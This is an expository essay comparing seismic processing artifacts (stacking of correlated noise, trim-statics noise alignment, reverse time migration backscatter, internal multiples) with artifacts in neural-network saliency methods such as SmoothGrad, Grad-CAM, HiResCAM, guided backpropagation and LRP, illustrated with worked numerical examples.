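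## Stacking and averaging

Averaging shifted saliency maps removes the network's pixel-grid pattern, just as stacking seismic traces removes noise. But stacking can also strengthen an event that no reflector produced, because noise from one source can reach every receiver and processing can align previously unrelated noise.

### The square-root gain

Stacking $n$ traces gives the full gain of $\sqrt n$ only if the noise is independent from trace to trace. If the noise on each trace has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the noise on any two traces has a correlation of $\rho$, the average still contains noise of

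$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the noise in 64 traces has a pairwise correlation of 0.1, stacking them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 3, instead of the 8 expected with uncorrelated noise, and adding more traces cannot raise that factor above 3.2.

The echo also has to arrive at the same time on every trace. If its arrival times vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the average keeps a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2 f^2\tau^2}$ of a component with frequency $f$. When $\tau$ is 4 milliseconds, 75 per cent of a 30-hertz component remains but only 32 per cent of a 60-hertz one, so misalignment blurs the stacked echo as well as weakening it.

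Migration turns bursts of noise into arcs, but stacking can still weaken them. If the bursts in different shots are unrelated, stacking the images from 64 shots makes the arcs eight times weaker. Smoothing the finished image over neighbouring points weakens the arcs less, because those points lie on many of the same arcs.

### Reproducing a pilot trace

Many timing errors arise just below the surface. A ten-metre layer of loose soil with a wave speed of 500 m/s delays an echo by 15 milliseconds more than the same thickness of firm rock at 2,000 m/s, and the thickness of the soil varies from station to station. Processors correct these delays with statics, which shift each whole trace by a constant time.

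To find trim statics, a program compares each trace with a pilot trace, a model of what the traces should look like. For each shift in a range, it multiplies the two traces sample by sample and adds up the products. It then keeps the shift with the largest sum. According to DUG's software manual *Trim Statics*, the pilot can come from a stack of part of the gather or from another dataset.

Bancroft, Richards and Ursenbach (2000), in *Statics*, deliberately misused the method on a section from the Middle East. They treated the shapes of its layers as if delays near the surface had caused them, allowed shifts of up to 250 milliseconds either way, and compared the traces over a two-second window. Their pilot was a stack of 25 traces from a part of the section with steady, flat reflections. The new stack had clear flat layers that matched the pilot all the way across, even where the original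 section was poor. It looked much better than the original, but it no longer contained any structure worth drilling.

They then repeated the procedure with a pilot from Alberta. The result looked just as good, but the Middle Eastern section now resembled Alberta's geology. In further runs they moved and shortened the comparison window, and the stack matched the pilot only inside the window, whereas the extent of real layers would not depend on where the window was set.

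The procedure works because noise always resembles a pilot a little better at some shifts than at others. Without shifting, some traces correlate slightly positively with the pilot and others slightly negatively, so the resemblance cancels in the stack. Choosing the best shift for each trace makes nearly all the correlations positive. If each correlation is 0.15 and the traces are otherwise unrelated, the average of 100 traces has a correlation of 0.83 with the pilot. Stacking correctly strengthens the resemblance the traces share, but they share it only because the program chose shifts that matched them to the pilot.

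### A formula for noise alignment

Ursenbach and Bancroft (2000), in *Noise alignment in trim statics*, measured the effect on synthetic traces of pure noise. For each of ten random pilots they generated $n$ unrelated traces, shifted each to its best match, stacked them, and computed the correlation between stack and pilot. With one trace per stack the average correlation was about 0.32, and with 50 it was 0.9. They fitted the results with

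$$1 - C \approx 0.18\left[1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2t_{\max}/v + 1}}\right]\sqrt{\frac{w}{v\,n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the average correlation, $w$ is the length of the comparison window, $t_{\max}$ is the largest shift allowed in either direction, and $v$ is the duration of the pulse, roughly one cycle of its main frequency. The first factor shrinks as the number of possible shifts grows. The second shrinks as the fold grows, and it increases with the window length because a longer stretch of noise is harder to match.

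With 100 traces, a window of one second, a pulse of 0.03 seconds and shifts of up to 0.1 seconds, the formula gives $C \approx 0.82$, even though the traces contain no echo. A fold of 400 raises $C$ to 0.91, while a window of two seconds lowers it to 0.75. High fold normally makes a stack more trustworthy, but here it makes the false layers clearer.

Ursenbach and Bancroft call a correlation of 0.7 moderate alignment and 0.9 good alignment. They advise caution from 0.6 upwards, unless the individual traces already have a good signal-to-noise ratio. The formula should hold for shifts above 0.06 seconds, pulses between 0.02 and 0.16 seconds, and values of $w/n$ below 0.03 seconds. It describes the worst case, because when there is a real echo, the noise alone doesn't determine the best shift.

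*Playing with Fire*, a magazine article that Ursenbach co-wrote, applies the formula to the Middle Eastern section, where the fold rises from 24 at the top of the window to 280 at the bottom. It estimates the apparent signal-to-noise ratio, $C/(1-C)$, as 2 at the top and 10 at the bottom. The settings listed in the article give about 1.3 and 7, and the value for the top lies outside the formula's range. With either pair of values, the false layers should become clearer with depth, as they did in the section.

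Processors usually apply trim statics directly only if the shifts are small, for example below 6 milliseconds. They split larger shifts into one part for each source and one for each receiver, since a patch of loose soil should delay every trace recorded there by the same amount. In a survey with 1,000 sources and 500 receivers, this leaves 1,500 shifts to choose instead of half a million, which makes it much harder to align noise with the pilot.

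Another safeguard is to repeat the alignment with different settings. Ursenbach (2000), in *Distinguishing noise alignment from signal alignment in statics calculations*, found that shifts chosen for noise spread over whatever range the program allows. With a limit of 250 milliseconds, their average size is about 125 milliseconds, and doubling the limit doubles the average. Shifts chosen for a real echo stop growing once the limit is wide enough to cover the true delays. In a test with equally strong signal and noise, long windows aligned the signal and short windows aligned the noise.

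A pilot can also be wrong when the echoes are real. The strength of some reflections changes with the distance between source and receiver, and may change from positive to negative. In a simple stack, the positive and negative values cancel, so the pilot lacks the echo it should help to align. *AVO Projected Pilot Trace for Dynamic Trim Statics* warns that trim statics based on such a pilot may do more harm than good, and proposes a pilot that accounts for the change in strength.

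### Noise from a distant platform

At the Valhall oil field in the North Sea, receivers lie along cables buried about a metre beneath the sea floor. Artman's *Time sections from synthesized shot gathers at Valhall* uses recordings that these receivers made without an airgun. In the ideal case, correlating the background noise at one receiver with the noise at each of the others gives the traces that a shot at the first receiver would have produced. Artman corrected these artificial shots for the distance between source and receiver, using velocities from conventional surveys, and stacked them.

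The sections contained strong, flat events, which looked believable because conventional surveys had shown flat, even layers at shallow depth there. Other researchers had interpreted such events as geology after processing only two-dimensional parts of the data. The events made less sense in three dimensions, because on the neighbouring line of midpoints, 150 m away, some had disappeared and others had shifted by about a quarter of a second. If the same wave had caused the shifted events on both lines, it would have crossed the gap at 600 m/s, which Artman considered too slow to be believable.

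The events came from a production facility 40 km away. Its noise travelled through the water to the receivers without reflecting from any layer. At that distance the wavefront is almost straight, so the delay between two receivers a given distance apart is nearly the same anywhere along a cable. Noise that survives stacking at one midpoint therefore appears at about the same time at the next, and the resulting row looks like a flat layer.

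Several tests supported this explanation. When Artman used the speed of sound in water, 1,450 m/s, for the distance correction, almost all the events disappeared. At that speed, a direct wave takes 0.69 seconds to travel a kilometre along the cable. The correction for 1,450 m/s moves it to time zero, whereas a correction for 1,600 m/s leaves it at 0.29 seconds, where it can look like an echo. Stacking only a narrow slice of data around the direct wave reproduced several of the events, as did stacking a simulation of that wave.

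Artman deleted everything up to the arrival of the direct wave, and the events stayed, which at first seemed to contradict the explanation. The correlation had surrounded the arrival with a long ringing, and part of that ringing remained after the deletion. In recordings from the following day, which had less ringing, the same deletion removed all the obvious flat events.

### Data migrated in separate bins

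Processors often migrate parts of a dataset, called bins, separately and then stack the images. A bin might contain the traces from one shot, or all traces with the same offset (the distance between source and receiver). Even with correct velocities and no noise, each partial image can contain false reflectors. In *Kinematic Artifacts in Prestack Depth Migration*, Stolk and Symes attribute them to the loss of information about the direction of the waves.

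An echo's direction can be calculated from the wave speed and the echo's slowness, the rate at which its arrival time changes along the surface. If receivers stand 10 m apart and the echo reaches each one 2.5 milliseconds after the one before, then in rock with a wave speed of 2,000 m/s it arrives at 30 degrees from the vertical. Moving only the receiver gives the direction of the returning wave, and moving only the source gives the direction of the outgoing wave. Migration can trace both waves into the ground, and the reflector lies where their paths meet and their travel times add up to the recorded time.

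In a bin with a fixed offset, source and receiver always move together, so the data contain only the sum of the slownesses at the source and receiver. If the sum is 0.4 seconds per kilometre, they could be 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.2. In simple rock, the arrival time usually determines which pair of values is correct. But where a body of slow rock bends the waves, several paths can connect a point at the surface with a point below. Different pairs of paths may then fit the same echo, and migration places a reflector where the paths in each pair meet.

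Stolk and Symes simulated a flat reflector 2 km down, beneath a lens of slow rock. When they migrated the data recorded at an offset of 1 km, the echo from one small piece of the reflector produced events of roughly equal strength at three positions, only one of which was correct. In a more realistic model, some of the energy from a reflector at a depth of 2,400 to 2,500 m appeared at 2,100 to 2,200 m, about 400 m to the side of where it was reflected. Both tests used synthetic data, since real data from such places seldom come with a velocity model known to be right.

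These kinematic artifacts change position from one bin to the next, while the real reflector stays in the same place. If the velocity model is right and the sources and receivers cover the surface densely, the full stack cancels the artifacts. The stacked image of the lens model showed only the real reflector. The artifacts cause the most trouble before stacking, because seismic processors judge a velocity model by whether the separate images agree. Migration methods that use the whole dataset to compute each point of each partial image avoid the problem.

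The cancellation depends on adding positive and negative values. If a processor summed the absolute values of the partial images instead, every artifact would contribute to the result.

### SmoothGrad as a stack

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps in much the same way as a stack averages traces. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that gradients can change sharply over tiny distances. They altered a photograph so slightly that it looked the same throughout, and followed the gradient of one pixel along the way. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version correctly. They therefore average the map over $n$ noisy copies:

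$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_i),$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh set of random pixel changes.

The square-root gain requires independent noise, and SmoothGrad meets this condition more reliably than a seismic stack does. The computer draws the noise for each copy independently, so the random variations in the maps are independent too. Averaging over 50 copies reduces a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in a pixel's gradient to $0.14\sigma$.

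The mean can still contain false features. Averaging preserves anything that appears in the same form on every copy, and using more copies only makes it clearer. The grid from strides and pooling survives because it comes from the network's layout. The suppressor in the model $x_1 - x_2$ also survives, because the model's gradient is $(1,-1)$ for every input.

Mathematically, the average of the gradients is the gradient of an average:

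$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of the photograph. This average can lack features that the original score has. Suppose part of a network computes $|x|$, as a detector might if it responds equally to dark-on-light and light-on-dark edges. At $x = 0.1$ the gradient is 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the gradient is $+1$ on 58 per cent of the copies and $-1$ on the rest, so the average is only 0.16. The positive and negative gradients mostly cancel, which is also how a pilot trace can lose an echo that changes sign.

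### Absolute values before or after averaging

Taking absolute values before averaging can preserve such a feature, but it also stops the noise from cancelling. Suppose the gradient of an unimportant pixel is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.80\sigma$, however many copies are averaged.

This floor hides weak features. Suppose another pixel has a steady gradient of $0.5\sigma$ under the same noise. Averaging the signed gradients over 50 copies gives $0.5\sigma$ with $0.14\sigma$ of remaining noise, so the pixel stands out. Taking absolute values first gives $0.90\sigma$ against a background of $0.80\sigma$. That difference of $0.10\sigma$ is hardly larger than the random variation left in each average, about $0.09\sigma$.

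Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave "clearer pictures" on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest that the sign of a gradient depends on the context. A network may recognise a white ball on a dark background by its bright pixels, and a black ball on a bright background by its dark ones. This is a good reason to ignore the sign when displaying a finished map. Their formula averages signed gradients, and taking the absolute value afterwards removes the sign without adding the floor of $0.80\sigma$.

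The noisy copies can cause problems when their pixel values fall outside the valid range. If values run from 0 to 1, symmetric noise pushes a purely white pixel above 1 in half of the copies, and noise of 20 per cent pushes a pixel at 0.1 below zero in 31 per cent of them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats such values as a source of extra noise in the map and puts its share as high as 12.6 per cent, but that figure reflects how often samples leave the valid range, not how much error they cause in the map.

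In weather forecasting, the noisy copies can be physically impossible. Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting* that random noise can turn a balanced atmosphere into one that violates conservation of mass. When they mapped how a network's rainfall forecast depended on wind, SmoothGrad with 50 copies blurred the speckle without recovering the physical structure. If a network was trained only on real atmospheres, averaging over such copies includes gradients from states unlike any in its training data.

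### Grad-CAM averages too early

Grad-CAM also averages, but over positions in one image instead of over copies, and it averages the gradient before multiplying by the filter responses. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this order can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use.

Suppose a filter responds with 1 at each of two positions, and the score is twice the first response plus zero times the second. The gradients are $(2, 0)$, and the contributions to the score are also $(2, 0)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get 1 and multiplies the responses by it, which gives $(1, 1)$, so the unused position is as bright as the used one. If the responses are $(1, 3)$, the contributions are still $(2, 0)$, but Grad-CAM gives $(1, 3)$, and the unused position is brighter than the used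 one.

The error can also hide evidence against a class. If the responses are $(1, 1)$ and the gradients are $(3, -1)$, the second position lowers the score by 1. Grad-CAM again gives $(1, 1)$, so both positions appear to support the class equally. If the gradients are $(2, -2)$, the map is blank, although both positions affect the score.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose, first multiplies the gradient at each position by the response at that position, then adds up the results over all the filters. In these examples it gives the correct contributions. In tests on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. For one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had also contributed.

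HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only when a single fully connected layer follows it. A fully connected layer gives every position its own weight, so averaging those weights, as Grad-CAM does, loses information. Many newer networks average each grid of responses before applying the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a grid, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps at that last convolutional layer.

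VGG-16, the network in the greyhound-and-book example, has three fully connected layers after its last convolution. Grad-CAM's averaging could therefore have produced the highlight on the book. HiResCAM has no full guarantee for this network either, but comparing the two maps would show whether the highlight depends on the averaging.

Grad-CAM and the migration of separate bins both discard location information before the final sum. A common-offset bin lacks one part of the slowness, and Grad-CAM discards the positions of the gradients. The seismic stack can still cancel the resulting artifacts because they appear in different places in different bins. Grad-CAM sums different filters from the same image, and there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel in the same way.

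### Where attribution has a pilot trace

People who tune an attribution method usually expect a good map to look a certain way, such as a bright dog on a dark background for a photograph of a dog. If they adjust the settings until the map matches, their expectation acts as a pilot trace.

Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level and number of copies by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. One of their criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object rather than the background. Later users have adopted the same settings. For example, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) map which pixels of a training image influenced a prediction, using SmoothGrad with 10 per cent noise and 50 copies to make the maps "more visually appealing".

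Bacha and George also tested their maps without relying on appearance. They kept only the most influential 10 per cent of the pixels in a training image, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the error on the test image. The error fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about influence. The test used a different dataset, 5 per cent noise and 30 copies, so it doesn't show that the settings for the displayed maps were the best.

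Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, warn against letting users judge maps by what they expect to see. Suppose every training X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to look for the cross. A correct map would highlight the cross, but a doctor would probably call it bad. Tuning the method until the map highlights the tumour would hide the network's reliance on the cross, which the map should reveal.

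Visual tuning is nevertheless much weaker than trim statics. Trim statics apply a separate shift to every trace, while a SmoothGrad user chooses only a noise level and a number of copies for the whole map, and those two settings cannot make pure noise look like a dog. The danger would be comparable if the user also chose which copies to keep. Suppose each map is pure noise on a grid of 100 cells, and the user keeps only those that correlate positively with an outline of the dog. The kept maps have an average correlation of only 0.08 with the outline, but the average of 400 of them has a correlation of about 0.85.

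The method itself can also introduce a pilot. RefineCAM, developed by Domeniconi and colleagues, sharpens maps by multiplying a detailed map from an early layer by coarser maps from deeper layers. The early map is noisy, and multiplying by the deeper maps suppresses whatever lies outside their bright areas. If the early map contained only noise, the product would still be bright only where the deeper maps are bright. Unlike the trace from Alberta, the deeper maps come from the same network and photograph as the early map, so they contain relevant evidence. But the outline of the result cannot independently confirm them.

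The method closest to trim statics allows for movement between maps before combining them. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) argues that noise in the input often moves a highlight instead of just changing its brightness. Max-pooling is one cause. Suppose the two largest values in a block are 0.50 and 0.48, and the noise at each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The smaller value then overtakes the larger on about 44 per cent of the noisy copies (ignoring the other two positions), and the whole gradient moves to the smaller value's position. In transformers, noise can change which parts of the image exchange information, so highlights can move further.

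If highlights move from map to map, SmoothGrad blurs them, just as timing errors blur a stack. WassersteinGrad replaces the ordinary average with a Wasserstein barycenter, the map that takes the least total work to turn into the individual maps. Work is the amount of brightness moved times the square of the distance. Suppose two maps have equal spikes, one at position 2 and the other at position 6. The ordinary average has two half-height spikes at those positions, while the exact barycenter has one full-height spike at position 4. The faster approximation that Essafouri and colleagues use blurs this spike slightly.

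WassersteinGrad does not need a pilot, so it cannot reproduce a map the user chose in advance. It is also less likely to build a shape out of pure noise. In one dimension, the barycenter takes the position below which a given share of each map's brightness lies and averages it across the maps. If the noise is evenly scattered, the resulting map is almost even.

But the barycenter can put a highlight where none of the maps had one. A spike at 4 is a sensible compromise if the two spikes are the same highlight in displaced positions. If the network relies on a dog on some copies and on a book on others, the barycenter may highlight the empty table between them. SmoothGrad would do better in that case because it would show both.

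A barycenter requires positive brightness, so the method also takes absolute values first, which brings back the floor of $0.80\sigma$. If a map has 10,000 pixels with noise of $\sigma$, and 100 of them also have a true gradient of $5\sigma$, noise in the other 9,900 pixels makes up 94 per cent of the total brightness.

Essafouri and colleagues report consistent improvements over other gradient methods in faithfulness, robustness and sparsity on a regional weather model. The gain in sparsity is weak evidence that the highlights are in the right place, because a barycenter gathers scattered highlights into a compact one whether or not they belong together, and a compact map scores well on sparsity.

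## Structure added by the velocity model, the backward rule or the baseline

Stacking cannot remove a false feature that appears at the same place in every partial image. Reverse time migration (RTM) creates such features when its velocity model contains sharp boundaries, because the simulated waves reflect from those boundaries. Attribution methods create such features when they replace the true derivative with another backward rule, or when they multiply the gradient by the image or by the difference between the image and a baseline.

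### Reflections inside the velocity model

RTM draws a reflector wherever the simulated source wave coincides with the recorded wave, run backward in time. In a smooth velocity model, a wave travelling down to a flat reflector keeps going down. A sharp boundary in the model reflects part of it back up, and the source and recorded waves then coincide in many more places.

Suppose the model has a speed of 2,000 m/s down to 1,000 m and 3,000 m/s below that, and a receiver beside the source records the boundary's echo at one second. The source wave passes 400 m at 0.2 seconds going down, and its reflection passes the same depth at 0.8 seconds coming up. The recorded wave, run backwards from one second, passes 400 m at 0.8 seconds, and its reflection from the model boundary passes there at 0.2 seconds. The two sets of waves therefore coincide twice at 400 m, as they do at every other depth above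 the boundary. If the densities are equal, the boundary reflects a fifth of a wave's amplitude, so the product of the waves at each coincidence is fairly weak. But the products all have the same sign, and together they form a smooth haze along the whole path, which geophysicists call backscatter noise.

The waves' directions distinguish the haze from a reflector. At a flat reflector, the source wave travels down and the echo travels up, whereas in the haze both travel the same way. *Mitigation of Artifacts in RTM with Migration Kernel Decomposition* (Zhan and Schuster, 2012) split the waves by direction and dropped the products of waves travelling the same way. On a model with a salt body, this removed the haze, whereas filtering out low frequencies left strong residues of it. The split needs much more storage than ordinary RTM.

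A sharp boundary can also produce a false image that looks like a real layer. Suppose the ground also has a reflector at 1,600 m, whose echo arrives at 1.4 seconds. RTM correctly places this echo at 1,600 m. But the backward-running echo also reflects from the model boundary, and at 0.7 seconds it meets the reflected source wave at a depth of 600 m. This creates a second reflector in the image at 600 m, where the ground has none. A wave that went down to 1,000 m, up to 600 m, down again to 1,000 m and back to the surface would also take 1.4 seconds, so the recorded time fits both paths. *Reducing artifacts of elastic reverse time migration by the deprimary technique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes false images of this kind, in which ordinary reflections follow paths that the real waves never took.

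De-primary RTM removes them by separating upgoing from downgoing waves and leaving out the combinations that produce the false images. In the example, it would drop the meeting at 600 m because the source wave was going up there. But imaging some real structures depends on the same combinations. Waves may reach the underside of an overhanging salt body only from below, and they reach a vertical salt wall travelling sideways. Sun and Fei (2021) say in *Flank-preserving deprimary reverse time migration* that the original technique cannot image steep structures at all. Their version, which they call a trade-off between ordinary and de-primary RTM, puts back part of the upgoing wavefield.

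### The doubled top of salt

When the model boundary lies only slightly too high, the false image ends up next to the real one. Xie, Whiteside and Wang, in *Remove RTM Artifacts Using Delayed Imaging Time Gathers*, explain in this way why the top of a salt body often appears twice. Suppose the sediment has a speed of 2,250 m/s and the salt 4,500 m/s, and the model places the top of the salt 25 m above its true position. When the waves reach the model boundary, they still have the travel time of 25 m of sediment left. The part that continues into the salt covers 50 m in that time, because salt is twice as fast. The part that reflects covers 25 m upwards. The image therefore shows one event 50 m below the model boundary and another 25 m above it. They are 75 m apart, and neither is at the true depth. In general, if the boundary is too shallow by $\delta$, the distance between them is

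$$\delta\left(1 + \frac{v_{\text{salt}}}{v_{\text{sediment}}}\right).$$

A distance of 75 m is about one wavelength, so the two events often merge into a single thick one. A sediment speed that is too high has the same effect, because the waves again reach the model boundary too early.

Xie and colleagues separate the false event from the real one by computing the image repeatedly with a small time shift between the two wavefields, in 41 steps from −240 to 240 milliseconds. As the shift changes, the two events slope in opposite directions, so a filter can tell them apart. Filtering out low frequencies doesn't work because both events have the same pulse shape. The extra images add about 20 per cent to the computing time. On surveys from the Gulf of Mexico, the salt top became thinner and clearer, although the researchers combined this filter with a second technique in some examples.

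The artifact matters most while processors are still building the velocity model. If they mark the upper of the two events as the top of the salt, they move the boundary further up and make the next image worse.

### Echoes that bounced more than once

Migration also produces false reflectors when a wave bounces between two layers before returning to the surface, because most methods assume that each wave reflects only once. Geophysicists call the echo of such a wave an internal multiple.

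In the example with boundaries at 1,000 m and 1,600 m, the direct echoes arrive at 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. Part of the second echo reflects down from the underside of the upper boundary, then back up from the lower one. This extra round trip takes 0.4 seconds, so the wave arrives at 1.8 seconds. If the rock below 1,600 m has a speed of 4,500 m/s, migration treats the arrival as a single reflection and draws a false boundary at 2,500 m.

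The multiple can also hide a real boundary. If the layers have equal densities, both boundaries reflect a fifth of the amplitude, and the multiple has 4 per cent of the amplitude of the second echo, with the opposite sign. A real boundary at 2,500 m that reflected 0.8 per cent of the amplitude would send back an echo of the same size as the multiple at the same moment. The two would cancel, and the boundary would not appear in the image.

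In *Data‐driven retrieval of primary plane‐wave responses*, Meles, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used RTM to image a synthetic model with gently sloping layers. The image made from the full data contained many false boundaries and did not show several real ones. They then estimated the single reflections by repeatedly combining the recordings with one another, which requires no velocity model, and migrated only those. The false boundaries largely disappeared and the missing real ones appeared. Both images used a smoothed version of the true velocities. Smoothing is a common remedy for backscatter noise because a smooth model reflects very little, but it does not remove multiples, which are in the data.

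In the Santos Basin off Brazil, oil lies in carbonate rock below a strongly reflecting layer of salt. The most troublesome multiples there bounce between the sea floor and the top of the salt, and migration places them at the depth of the reservoir. *Three‐dimensional Marchenko internal multiple attenuation on narrow azimuth streamer data* (Staring and Wapenaar, 2020) predicts these multiples from the recordings and subtracts them, and reports that this improved the interpretation of the reservoir. The subtraction uses a filter to fit the prediction to the data, and a filter that adjusts too freely can also remove real echoes.

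Near a steep salt wall, a wave may reflect from a flat layer and then from the wall. This double bounce contains information about the wall that single reflections lack, and RTM can use it if the velocity model contains the flat layer as a sharp boundary. But *A modeling study of pre-processing considerations for reverse-time migration* (Jones, 2008) found on synthetic data from a North Sea salt dome that standard methods for removing multiples also delete these echoes. Those methods treat an echo as noise if its delay doesn't grow in the usual way with the distance between source and receiver, and in a gather over a right-angled corner, the arrival time of a double bounce doesn't change with that distance at all.

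### Backward rules that replace the derivative

Several attribution methods send the score back through something other than the true derivative, because the gradient usually gives a speckled map.

The simplest changes to the backward rule are at the ReLU. Guided backpropagation passes the backward signal only where both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, requires only the signal to be positive. The table shows the result for four ReLUs.

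| Input in the forward pass | Signal from the layer above | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward rule for the weighted sums instead. It divides the score layer by layer, starting from the output, among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, whose output is then 2. LRP's basic rule, the z-rule, assigns them 3, 1 and −2. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this rule amounts to gradient times input. The $z^+$-rule counts only the positive contributions, so it divides the 2 in the ratio of 3 to 1 and assigns 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which removes the evidence against the class. Deep Taylor Decomposition, a related method,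 uses the $z^+$-rule for most layers.

### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

A small network shows what can happen when a rule drops negative signals. Its input is a patch of two pixels, and it has 16 filters, two identical filters for each of eight evenly spaced directions. The score adds the response of one filter in each pair and subtracts the response of the other, so it is zero for every patch.

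For the patch $(1, 1)$, the filters $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1)$ have active ReLUs. The true gradient adds each filter once and subtracts it once, which gives zero. Guided backpropagation drops the subtracted terms and returns $(1.71, 1.71)$, a brighter copy of the patch. The map therefore shows the image, although the network's output never depends on the image.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove a general version for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For a patch $y$, guided backpropagation averages over the filters $w$, each multiplied by its weight $V$ in the next layer if that weight is positive. With many filters, the average approaches

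$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y>0)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The first factor is a positive number. In the second, the ReLU has kept only filters that point to the same side as $y$. Their sideways components cancel, because every direction to the left of $y$ is as likely as its mirror image to the right, and what remains points along $y$. Each patch therefore returns as a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies form an image. The copy is better in its patterns than in its contrast, because every patch comes back with about the same strength. For the true gradient, the first factor is the average of $V$ itself, which is zero, so the map is noise.

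The proof requires many more filters than there are pixels in a patch, and convolutional networks meet this condition because their filters are small. In the experiments, a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable image of a cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise because each unit takes the whole photograph as input. The plain deconvnet also gave noise until the researchers added max-pooling. Max-pooling usually selects positions where the filter responded, so it restores the forward-pass information that the deconvnet rule ignores.

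The argument is weaker for trained weights, which are not random. Nie and colleagues infer that two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 send back nearly the same map because their weights have nearly the same histogram, but weights with the same histogram can be arranged in a different order. The experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 photographs, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation and deconvnet than with the gradient. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed strongly, while the other two hardly changed.

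In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the input image. Early filters respond mostly to edges, and later layers drop much of the background, so the saliency map tends to show a clean outline of the main object.

### Rules that lose the later layers

The $z^+$-rule fails for a different reason. At every layer, it multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend to send every signal in the same direction.

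Compare these two matrices:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^+ = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $H$ twice only doubles a signal, so six layers of $H$ turn $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 8)$, which are still 90 degrees apart. $H^+$ is $H$ with its negative entry set to zero. Six layers of $H^+$ turn the same two signals into $(13, 8)$ and $(8, 5)$, which are about 0.4 degrees apart. A saliency map shows only relative brightness, so the two maps would look the same.

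*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that products of non-negative matrices converge in this way if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and any two columns are both non-zero in at least one row. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, every later matrix keeps the result inside the cone, and the cone narrows with each layer. The last layers of a network decide between the classes, but their signal has to pass through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels, and by then it can change only the overall brightness of the map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the paper's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

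To measure the convergence in real networks, the researchers replaced the signal at the last layer with random vectors and compared the signals that reached the first layer. They used 200 photographs and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet50 and a six-layer network. For nearly every altered rule, the cosine similarity of the results reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the z-rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals influence each other. DeepLIFT also converged when the researchers removed that influence.

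PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which correct for suppressor variables, were among the methods that converged. Both multiply each layer's weights by a covariance matrix, which turns all the filters towards the direction in which the data vary most. The correction therefore removes much of the information about which class the map is for, along with the suppressors. For PatternAttribution, the evidence is measurements on one set of trained patterns, not a proof.

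A common fix uses the z-rule in the last, fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the class then changed the brightness of whole regions, but not the fine detail within them. The coarse layout of such a map is therefore more reliable than its outlines.

### Altered rules in 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain guided backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule with one theory. Both rules drop terms that point away from the forward signal, so the signal they send back at each layer is closer to that layer's input. Aligning one layer helps to align the next, until the map resembles the input image. For a random network, the proof no longer requires Gaussian weights, only weights that favour no direction. Consistent with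 this, in tests on VGG-16, weights spread evenly around a ring reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights drawn evenly from a square, which favours the diagonals, did clearly worse.

Zheng and colleagues also dispute the claim that the later layers don't matter. When they set nearly all the weights in those layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content, whereas randomizing the weights had left the maps almost unchanged. So "independent of the later layers" is too strong as a general description. The result doesn't refute the proof by Sixt and colleagues, because that proof excludes matrices with empty or non-overlapping columns, and deleting most of the weights makes such columns likely.

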